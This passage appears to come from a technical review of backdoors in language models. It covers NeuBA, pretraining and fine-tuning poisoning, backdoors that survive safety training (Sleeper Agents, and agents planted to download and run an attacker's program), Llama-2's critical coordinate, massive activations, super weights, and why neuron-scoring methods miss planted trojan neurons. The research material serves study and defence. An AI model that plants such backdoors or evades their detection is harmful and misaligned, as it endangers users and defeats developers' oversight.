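The attackers in both studies know which task they are targeting. The 2023 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* distinguishes such task-specific backdoors from task-agnostic ones, which an attacker installs without knowing what the model will be used for. Its main early example of a task-agnostic backdoor is the neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA), from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. Zhang and colleagues developed NeuBA mostly at Tsinghua University and are not the team behind TrojanLM.

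In NeuBA, a trigger forces the model's whole output vector to preset values, so the attacker can control the label without ever seeing the user's classifier. To install the triggers, the attacker continues pretraining with two objectives. On ordinary text, the model keeps doing its original pretraining task. The attacker also makes a copy of each text with a trigger inserted, and trains the model to give that trigger's preset vector for the copy. The total error is the sum of the two:

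total error = pretraining error on clean text + distance of triggered outputs from their preset vectors

A toy example shows why this fixes the label. Suppose the output vector has four entries, and that a trigger always produces (1, 1, −1, −1). A user trains a classifier that predicts "positive" when the weighted sum of the entries is above zero, and its weights turn out to be 0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and 0.1. The trigger's score is

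0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.6

so every text with this trigger gets the label "positive". A second trigger with the opposite vector would score −0.6 and always give "negative".

In this example, setting any one of the four entries to zero still leaves a score above zero, so no single entry decides the outcome. These output values are the "neurons" in NeuBA's name. The training that produces them can change weights anywhere in the model, and the experiments did not trace the backdoor to one hidden unit.

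The attacker can't know in advance which label a trigger will give, because the user's classifier starts from random weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore installed six triggers with widely separated vectors, so that each label would probably have at least one trigger. For BERT, the triggers were mathematical symbols such as ≡ and ⊗. The attacker finds out which label a trigger gives by submitting it alone to the finished system.

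The team tested the attack on review classification, toxicity detection and spam detection. The table shows the results for BERT after fine-tuning and the effect of two defences. One resets BERT's final layer to random values before fine-tuning, and the other, Fine-Pruning, removes dormant units and then fine-tunes the model again.

| False label | ASR, no defence | ASR, final layer reset | ASR, Fine-Pruning |
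|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 100% | 58.0% | 8.7% |
| Negative review | 93.0% | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| Toxic comment | 99.9% | 26.6% | 9.3% |
| Harmless comment | 91.9% | 75.9% | 44.6% |
| Spam | 99.2% | 26.7% | 2.1% |
| Not spam | 92.5% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

Without a defence, the backdoor lowered BERT's clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points. In RoBERTa, a similar model, the attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100%. With small chessboard patches as triggers, two image networks gave the false label every time on three image tasks.

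These rates are averages over five fine-tuning runs and count only the most successful trigger for each label. The attack was much less successful in some runs. For the label "harmless comment", the standard deviation between runs was 16 percentage points.

Backdoors with rare triggers survived fine-tuning best. When the trigger was a token that appeared in the user's fine-tuning data, the average attack success rate fell sharply, to below 20% for spam detection. Higher learning rates also weakened the backdoor, as they had in Kurita and colleagues' experiments.

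Fine-Pruning was the most effective defence overall and lowered BERT's clean performance by at most 1.2 points. However, Zhang and colleagues tried pruning between 10% and 60% of the units and, for each dataset, chose the share that best stopped NeuBA while preserving accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the triggers could not choose the share this way. The pruned units were outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, and there could be a great many of them. The result therefore suggests that NeuBA depended on less active parts of BERT, but not that it depended on only a few neurons.

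Pruning was less reliable on images. In one network, the attack success rate was still 82.1% after pruning for one of the two labels in a waste-sorting task, and pruning lowered clean accuracy by five points on photographs of cats and dogs.

Later task-agnostic attacks also used preset outputs. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) used an untampered reference model to keep outputs normal on clean text, and suggested presetting the output for every token in tasks that label each word. *LMSanitator* (2023) found that such backdoors gradually faded as the fine-tuning dataset grew. They persisted under prompt-tuning, which requires fewer resources and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged.

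### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Weight poisoning and NeuBA require the victim to download the attacker's checkpoint. The companies behind the main chatbots train their own models, but much of their pretraining text comes from the public web, where an outsider can add documents.

Earlier experiments on pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning a fixed share would soon require an unrealistic number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then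 random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The team measured success by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

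The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Reaching an ASR above 80% took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number also depended on the learning rate, ranging from 20 at the highest setting to 90 at the lowest. "Near-constant" therefore means the number hardly depends on the amount of clean data, not that 250 is enough for any backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, likewise limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour.

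Other work suggests that similar attacks are practical. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in web comments has a 0.13% chance of reaching a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. For fine-tuning attacks, *PoisonForge* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 38.8% across 12 models when ten examples, or 1% of the training set, were poisoned.

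Searching the training text for the payload may not help either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz et al. (2026) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach models a secret response that never appeared in the training data.

### Surviving safety training

Souly and colleagues tested their gibberish backdoor on models that had only been pretrained. Before releasing a model, companies normally post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which might remove the backdoor.

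Evidence is mixed on whether backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a backdoor that made models output gibberish survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. According to Souly and colleagues, backdoors in the same study that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not survive. They also describe *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned two backdoors into a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that both persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. However, those backdoors did not come from poisoned pretraining data.

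Souly and colleagues simulated safety training on their own language-switching backdoor by training models to answer German questions in English. Fewer than 100 such examples considerably weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. But these examples directly opposed the payload, and a developer who doesn't know the payload could not choose training data so precisely.

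The most complete test to date covers agents that run commands on a computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then put each model through three stages of clean post-training: fine-tuning on examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

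One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. In most of the evaluation, each agent had 32 attempts at every prompt, which counted as a success if the command appeared in at least one of them.

| Model size | File path, average per attempt | File path, at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string, at least once in 32 attempts |
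|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.7% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable to both triggers, although results varied widely between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% across three runs. The wording of the poisoned documents mattered even more. The documents used to get these results stated the link between trigger and command as a fact, for example in a note about a software change. When the documents instead imitated conversations in which an assistant ran the command, the success rate on the largest model fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

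This backdoor needed far more poisoned documents than Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. A share of 0.1% is roughly half a million documents of the length Hu and colleagues used. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and the team did not test the more effective file-path trigger with so few documents.

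Post-training also made the backdoor easier to trigger. After pretraining, one of the three largest models ran the command on only 1.3% of file-path prompts because it had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. After the first stage of clean fine-tuning, all three ran it on at least 83.8% of these prompts. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could miss a backdoor that works in the finished agent.

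## One coordinate that can disable Llama 2 (2023–2026)

In December 2023, Zhao and colleagues reported that coordinate 2100 of Llama-2-13B was a "natural Trojan", but wrote that they did not know why it existed. The likely explanation, based on later research on unusually large values inside language models, is that the coordinate carries a constant that the rest of the model depends on.

### Removing one coordinate at a time

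Zhao and colleagues found the unit with CASPER, their tool for measuring how much each part of a language model affects its output. For a single unit, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the output scores, N(x).
2. Run the same prompt again with the unit set to zero at every token, and record the new scores, M(x).
3. Take the absolute difference between the two, and average it over m prompts.

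The result is the average indirect effect:

average indirect effect = (1/m) Σᵢ |N(xᵢ) − M(xᵢ)|

Suppose the model gives its usual answer a score of 0.99 on one prompt and 0.91 on another, and zeroing a unit lowers these scores to 0.01 and 0.03. The differences are 0.98 and 0.88, so the average indirect effect is 0.93. The paper calls the scores logits, but the values it reports lie between 0 and 1, so they are likely probabilities, which would make 1 the largest possible effect.

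CASPER's units are residual coordinates, measured at the output of each layer. Llama-2-13B has 5,120 of them, and nearly all had an effect close to 0. Coordinate 2100 had an effect close to 1 in the second and third layers. The same coordinate stood out in the third layer of Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that other developers made by fine-tuning Llama-2-13B. In the smaller Llama-2-7B, coordinate 2533 had the largest effect, in the second layer.

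Zhao and colleagues then varied the value of coordinate 2100 from zero to six times its original size and measured how similar the new responses were to the original ones. A similarity of 1 means the response did not change.

| Value of coordinate 2100 | Response | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% to 600% of the original | Identical | 1 |
| About 50% to 70% | A generic refusal, such as "I am sorry" | About 0.2 |
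| Below about 50% | Gibberish | Close to 0 |

The prompts were harmful requests, which Llama 2 normally refuses, so the middle row shows a vaguer refusal replacing the usual one rather than a new kind of behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the coordinate seems to control the model's "intelligence". The test supports only the weaker claim that the model stops working when this value falls below a certain level, which could happen even if the coordinate did none of the computation behind the model's abilities.

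### Huge values that hardly change

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, measured the sizes of values in the residual stream and found that a handful were thousands of times larger than the rest. They call a value a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In each of the two Llama 2 models they studied closely, these values always occurred in the same two coordinates.

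| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 |
| Two largest values, averaged over 100 texts | 2,557 and −1,507 | −1,278 and −788 |
| Standard deviation of those values | 141 and 83 | 15 and 8 |
| Median magnitude | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tokens affected | The first token, and the first full stop or line break | The first token only |
| Layer where the values appear | Second | Fourth |

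In Llama-2-13B, the two values vary by only about 1% from one text to another. To find out whether the model uses them, Sun and colleagues set them to zero in the layer where they first appear. Perplexity on Wikipedia text (higher is worse) rose from 4.88 to 5,729, and average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 71.9% to 37.5%. Setting the same number of median-sized values to zero had no effect.

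Replacing the massive values with their averages left perplexity at 4.88 and accuracy at 71.9%. The model therefore depends on the values but makes little use of their small variations, so they work like a fixed bias.

The link between these values and CASPER's unit is inferred from matching indices. In each Llama 2 model, CASPER's dominant coordinate is one of the two massive ones. If the two findings were unrelated, the chance of both matches would be (2/5,120) × (2/4,096), or about 1 in 5 million. Sun and colleagues connect coordinate 2100 to an earlier study from Fudan University, not to CASPER.

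*Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, by the Fudan group (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), provides independent evidence that the coordinate matters. The group replaced the weights for one coordinate at a time with random numbers, in every layer of Llama-2-13B. Randomizing the weights for coordinate 2100 or 4743 did far more damage than for any other. The group then reset a single weight for coordinate 2100, in the step that rescales the residual stream before an early attention layer, and perplexity rose from 5.9 to 83,224.

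Multiplying that weight by four also harmed the model, which continued "Fudan University is located in" with strings like "tet tet at tete". After the same change at coordinate 4200, it could still answer "Shanghai". In CASPER's test, by contrast, raising the coordinate's value sixfold did no harm. Changing the weight alters how strongly one attention layer responds to the coordinate, whereas CASPER changed the value that all later layers receive.

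Llama-2-13B's language ability also depends on coordinates other than 2100. When the Fudan group left both outlier coordinates alone and removed the weights for the most important remaining coordinate, perplexity rose to only 11. Removing the weights for the ten most important remaining coordinates raised it above 500,000.

### What the constants do

The massive values affect the model mainly through attention. For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors from the residual stream, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output for that token is the weighted average of the corresponding value vectors.

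Before computing these vectors, the layer rescales the residual stream by dividing every entry by the root mean square, a measure of the vector's overall size. For the first token in Llama-2-13B, two entries almost completely determine this number:

√((1,278² + 788²) / 5,120) ≈ 21

After the division, the two massive entries are about −61 and −38, while an ordinary entry of 0.4 shrinks to 0.02. (The layer also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which this calculation leaves out.) The rescaled vector is therefore almost the same whatever the first word was, and so are its key and value.

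Sun and colleagues found that comparisons with this key tend to give slightly positive scores, while most other comparisons give negative ones. The first token therefore receives most of the attention, a pattern called an attention sink. Since its value vector hardly changes, the attention layer adds nearly the same vector to every later token. Removing the massive values eliminates this added vector and redirects attention in all later layers.

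If models develop massive activations to supply a constant, they shouldn't need them when something else supplies it. Sun and colleagues tested this by training a small GPT-2 model with an extra trainable key and value in its attention layers. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. But *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found that this change doesn't work in every model.

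### Reaching the coordinate through the prompt

Zhao and colleagues also tried to disable the models through the prompt alone, since anyone who can edit a model's internal values can already break it. They searched for text that would lower the dominant coordinate's value when added to the end of a prompt, and counted an attack as successful if the model responded with gibberish.

| Model | Success on 25 prompts | Success after moving the text to new prompts |
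|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 36% | 62% |
| Llama-2-7B | 24% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13B | 18% | 66% |

The second column covers 25 harmful and 25 harmless prompts. Its rates are higher than those in the first, probably because Zhao and colleagues transferred only text that had already worked once. The first column is based on fewer than ten successes per model.

These results don't show that a user can remove the massive activations. In Llama 2, a token's residual stream depends only on that token and the ones before it. Text added to the end of a prompt therefore cannot change the values at the first token, the only place where Llama-2-13B has massive activations. In Llama-2-7B, the added text also cannot change the values at the first full stop or line break if the prompt already contains one.

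The attack must have worked another way. It may have changed the coordinate's ordinary values at later tokens, or the models may have responded to nonsense with more nonsense. A comparison with random text of the same length would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

### A switch before the spike

CASPER also found the largest effects in the second and third layers of Llama-2-13B, before the massive activations appear in the fourth. Zeroing coordinate 2100 in the third layer removes a value that is not yet huge, and the fourth layer could still write a huge one.

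*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could explain this. In Llama-3.2-1B, the model with the one-neuron backdoor, massive activations start in the feed-forward layer of the second block. A single coordinate of that layer's input, number 894, switches them on. For the first token of one example text, this coordinate was 8.8 and all others were below 2 in magnitude. The layer's output then contained values of around 400.

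The gated design of the feed-forward layer turns a moderate input into a huge output. Let x be the value of coordinate 894, and let g and u be a neuron's gate and up weights for that coordinate. When x is large, it outweighs the other inputs, so both dot products are roughly proportional to it. If g is positive, then

activation ≈ (g × x) × (u × x) = g × u × x²

Doubling x therefore makes the activation about four times as large. Mao and colleagues calculated how strongly each of the layer's 8,192 neurons responds in this way, taking the length of its down vector into account. Neuron 1417 accounted for 99.98% of the sum of the squared responses. Its down vector has a few very large entries, which become the massive activations, so a natural spike in this model's residual stream comes almost entirely from one MLP neuron.

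Mao and colleagues gave the layer random inputs and moved the largest number to coordinate 894, which produced massive activations. When they moved the same number to coordinate 0 or 1742 instead, no massive activations appeared.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give a similar account of Llama-2-7B, in which an early feed-forward layer amplifies inputs that point in a particular direction. One or two layers near the end then cancel the resulting huge values by adding their opposites. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat the silu function as if it left its input unchanged, but Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of six models.

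If coordinate 2100 helps to switch on the massive activations in Llama-2-13B, zeroing it in an earlier layer would prevent them from forming. This would also fit the scaling test, because below some level the amplifier would produce too small a value, and above it the rescaling before each attention layer would remove most of the difference in size. This is a conjecture, because the evidence for a single switching coordinate comes from other models, and the coordinate that switches on a massive activation may not be one where the activation appears.

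### Super weights

The dependence can result from a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced massive activations to individual entries, which they call super weights, in the down vectors of early MLP neurons. In the first-generation Llama-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7003 in the third layer to coordinate 3968.

| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on seven tests |
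|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| 7,000 other large weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, so size alone does not explain its importance. Restoring the massive activation recovered a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight must also matter in other ways, perhaps because it affects tokens that have no massive activation.

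Without its super weight, the model favours common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without that weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues can locate a super weight by running one prompt. They look for a feed-forward layer in which one neuron's activation and one entry of the output are both exceptionally large. The candidate is the weight that connects them. They published the positions for several models, so they can be compared with the earlier findings.

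| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant coordinate in CASPER | 2533 | 2100 |
| Coordinates with massive activations | 1415 and 2533 | 2100 and 4743 |
| Coordinate to which the super weight writes | 2533 | 4743 |
| Layer of the super weight | Second | Fourth |

Massive activations first appear in the same layers. In Llama-2-7B, all three methods identify coordinate 2533. In Llama-2-13B, the super weight writes to 4743, not 2100, so it doesn't directly explain CASPER's finding. The same neuron might also write to 2100 through another entry of its down vector, but the published list includes only the one weight.

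Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions seems not to change these positions. Yu and colleagues found super weights in the same places in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as in the base models. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the same coordinates of Llama-2-13B before and after such training. This probably explains why Vicuna-13B shares coordinate 2100 with the model it was fine-tuned from.

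### Models that do not collapse

The early studies of this dependence focused on Llama models. Owen and colleagues set massive activations to zero in a wider range of models and found very different results. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Original | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
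| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The two Gemma 3 models belong to the same family, yet one degrades badly and the other hardly changes. OLMo-2-7B, the successor to OLMo-7B, has no massive activations by the usual definition. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. The damage showed only a weak tendency to be worse when the values rise sharply in the first few layers and stay constant until the last few.

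Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that developers can prevent massive activations by changing how a model rescales its residual stream, without making it worse at predicting text. A model's dependence on these activations therefore comes from particular design choices.

The evidence on super weights also varies, partly because of how the weights were chosen. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the weights on Yu and colleagues' list to zero in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, for example, perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951. In five other models, they removed the two largest weights instead, with no measurable effect.

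The five models in the second result may still have super weights, since Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest weight. One of the five, Llama-3.2-1B, collapses when its massive activations are set to zero. It therefore depends on a few values, and choosing weights by size missed their source. A fair test would use activation spikes to choose the weights in all ten models.

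*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) suggests that some kind of fragility is common. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, altering a very small set of neurons caused sudden drops in every ability tested. But a model that fails when a set of neurons is altered may not fail when only one coordinate is, so this finding is compatible with the differences Owen and colleagues found.

### Whether "trojan" is the right word

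Zhao and colleagues base the name "trojan neuron" on *Trojaning Attack*, the 2018 work in which exciting one chosen neuron changed a network's answer. Such a neuron has a high average indirect effect when the trigger is present, so they treat a high effect as the sign of a trojan neuron. But a high effect doesn't prove that a neuron is a trojan, because any part the model cannot do without will also have one, even if it has nothing to do with a backdoor.

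A planted trojan neuron can have the opposite profile. The rewritten neuron in Llama-3.2-1B is almost inactive on ordinary reviews, so zeroing it would change very little. If the same measure were applied to MLP neurons, this one would score near zero unless the test prompts contained a lone §.

Coordinate 2100 also lacks the main features of a backdoor. Nobody chose a trigger or a payload, and no known input switches off its massive activation. A backdoor needs a unit whose value depends on the kind of input, but this activation is nearly the same for every text, so it carries almost no information about what the user wrote.

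A critical unit may also be a poor place to install new behaviour. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 to 8,192 most important weights of two OLMo models on science questions, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, although they ran this comparison only once.

The term "natural trojan" therefore fits only in the broad sense of a unit whose suppression drastically changes the output. "Single point of failure" would be more accurate. An attacker with write access could use such a unit to disable a model, but could also do so by overwriting weights at random. The owner would notice the failure at once.

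Accidental damage may be the more practical concern. When developers quantize a model, one huge value makes them round all the other numbers more coarsely. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama-7B, simple rounding to eight bits raised perplexity from 5.68 to 5.83. Keeping only the massive activation at higher precision lowered it to 5.74.

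## Scoring neurons in language models, and what the scores miss (2021–2026)

Zeroing the planted neuron in Llama-3.2-1B would change very little unless the prompt contained its trigger, which a defender usually doesn't know. Most other methods for ranking neurons also run the model on ordinary text, so they can miss such a neuron too.

The most direct score is ablation. The version in *NEAT* (2025) compares the log-probability of the model's top answer with and without the neuron:

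effect(n) = log p(answer) − log p(answer with neuron n set to zero)

The effect of ablating a neuron resembles the average indirect effect that CASPER computes for residual coordinates. Measuring it requires a separate run for each neuron on each prompt. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 MLP neurons, so scoring them all on 100 prompts would take about 13 million runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect with methods that need less computation and ablate only the best candidates.

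### Gradient times activation

The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's activation measures how fast the output changes as the activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation estimates how much the output would change if the activation dropped to zero:

score(n) = |aₙ × ∂ log p(answer) / ∂aₙ|

If a neuron's activation is 4 and the log-probability rises by 0.5 per unit of activation, the score is 2. Ablating the neuron would lower the log-probability by exactly 2 if the log-probability were linear in the activation. One forward and one backward pass through the model give every neuron's score.

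The score takes little enough compute that Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, could score the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. They first checked the score against neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic by a slower method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

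They also tried eight scores as the first step in a search for small groups of neurons that work together, and counted the prompts on which at least one group passed ablation tests. Groups found with gradient times activation passed on 9.9% of prompts, compared with 6.3% for the gradient alone, 2.7% for the activation alone, and 2.9% for groups with randomly shuffled members. A neuron's activation is therefore a poor measure of its importance unless one also knows how the output responds to it.

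The estimate is inaccurate when the relationship is far from linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the layers after the neuron rather than to the neuron's own activation function. Correcting only for the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse. A correction for the whole network takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and a five-step version reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

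Another remedy is to measure a few neurons exactly. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt, the estimates for many neurons err in the same direction. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and used some of the results to shift the estimates for the others. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check only the highest estimates.

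Some important components get a score near zero. *AtP* (2024) describes two causes. Attention can be saturated, so a small change has no effect even though a large one would. A component can also have large positive and negative effects that cancel out. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that researchers therefore usually follow a gradient ranking with a causal test such as ablation.

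### Integrated gradients

Saturation can affect any neuron. Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 1 − e⁻ᵃ, where a is a neuron's activation, and that a is 4. The probability is then 0.98, and ablating the neuron would reduce it to 0. But the curve is almost flat at 4, with a gradient of 0.018, so gradient times activation estimates a drop of only 0.07.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient over the whole range from zero to the actual activation. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) used the method to measure the importance of input words, because saturation had made the ordinary gradients tiny. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied it to MLP neurons:

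score(n) = aₙ × (average of ∂p(answer)/∂aₙ at m evenly spaced activations up to aₙ)

They used m = 20. In the example above, this gives a score of 0.89, close to the true effect of 0.98.

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons that BERT uses to fill in facts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored neurons on about nine phrasings of each fact and kept those that scored high on most phrasings, which left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. This took 13.3 seconds per fact. As a baseline, they selected neurons by activation alone.

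| Change to the selected neurons | Selected by integrated gradients | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Probability of the right answer falls by 29.0% | Falls by 1.5% |
| Doubled | Rises by 31.2% | Falls by 1.3% |

The neurons selected by activation were almost as active on random text as on sentences that stated the fact. The neurons selected by integrated gradients contributed to the answer, but the answer kept most of its probability without them, so BERT doesn't store a fact in four neurons alone.

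The repeated gradients make this method require more computation. Arora, Wu and colleagues needed ten backward passes for it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), and Zhang and Wang estimate that it takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with at least 8 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues got better results from a method that uses a single backward pass and treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. With that method, they found about 200 MLP neurons that were enough to reproduce almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The parents are".

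They also found that explaining the same behaviour took about 100 times as many units when they scored the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output instead of its MLP neurons.

### Comparing two sets of prompts

A contrastive score needs no gradients. The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect, such as English and Chinese questions, and compares each neuron's average activation:

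difference(n) = average activation on set A − average activation on set B

A neuron can respond to the difference between the prompts without influencing the answer. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, therefore multiply the difference by the strength with which the neuron writes towards the answer:

score(n) = difference(n) × downₙ · (average stored vector for answer A − average stored vector for answer B)

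For the choice of language, answer A is a set of common English words and answer B is a set of common Chinese characters. The method takes two forward passes per pair of prompts and stores nothing for a backward pass, so it uses about a third of the memory of gradient methods. Liu, Li and Wu could run it on a 72-billion-parameter model with 2 GPUs, and they estimated that integrated gradients would need at least 11.

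A high contrastive score doesn't show that a neuron causes the behaviour. The 50 highest-scoring neurons for language in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B were all in the last four layers, and removing them had no effect on whether the model used English or Chinese. Removing the top neurons for arithmetic, factual recall or writing code didn't affect those behaviours either. The second factor in the score measures only a neuron's direct effect on the answer, and these neurons may mostly respond to a result that attention layers have already computed.

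### Why a silent neuron escapes

Each of these scores can miss a planted neuron on clean prompts. For example, a rewritten neuron in the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, similar to the one that responds to a lone §, might add 1 to the score of "Negative" relative to "Positive" for each unit of its activation, ignoring the final rescaling. In this example, when the trigger is present, gate · h is 5 and up · h is 3, so the activation is about 15. On an ordinary review, gate · h is −12, and the activation is about −0.0002.

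| Score (absolute value) | Cost per prompt | Ordinary review | Review with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | One run per neuron | 0.0002 | 15 |
| Gradient times activation | One forward and one backward pass | 0.0002 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | About 10 to 20 backward passes | 0.0002 | 15 |
| Contrastive | Two forward passes per pair | About 0 (against another ordinary review) | 15 (against an ordinary review) |

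Integrated gradients don't help, since they average over the range from zero to the actual activation, and here that range has almost no width.

The gradient with respect to the activation is still 1, because the down vector points towards "Negative" whether or not the gate is open. Ranking neurons by this gradient alone would not miss the planted neuron, but it would give the same score to any harmless neuron that writes equally strongly in that direction.

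Averaging over many prompts hides the neuron even if some of them contain the trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 does, the average effect is

(1 × 15 + 999 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.015

An ordinary neuron that shifts the score by 0.02 on every prompt would rank above the planted trojan neuron, which averages 0.015. A natural trojan neuron that shifts the score by 15 on every prompt would average a thousand times as much as the planted one, so ranking by average shift can put a natural trojan neuron at the top of the list and a planted one far down.

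Ranking neurons by their largest effect on any prompt would solve the averaging problem only if the sample includes the trigger. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, a sample of 100 prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker can also choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary text. Shilov and colleagues note that their search can similarly miss ordinary behaviours if too few of the prompts involve them.

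The contrastive score would find the planted neuron immediately if one set of prompts contained the trigger and the other did not. But a defender who can build those sets already knows the trigger and needs the score only to locate the backdoor.

### Neurons that can replace one another

Ablation can also miss an active and influential neuron if other neurons have the same effect. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. To study these neurons, the researchers removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones.

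| Neurons kept | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only the strongest | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Ablating these neurons one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. Other groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A backdoor carried by several interchangeable neurons could survive ablation in the same way. ABS, which searches image classifiers by raising one neuron's activation at a time, could still find such neurons if each could produce the payload alone.

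### How hard to push a neuron

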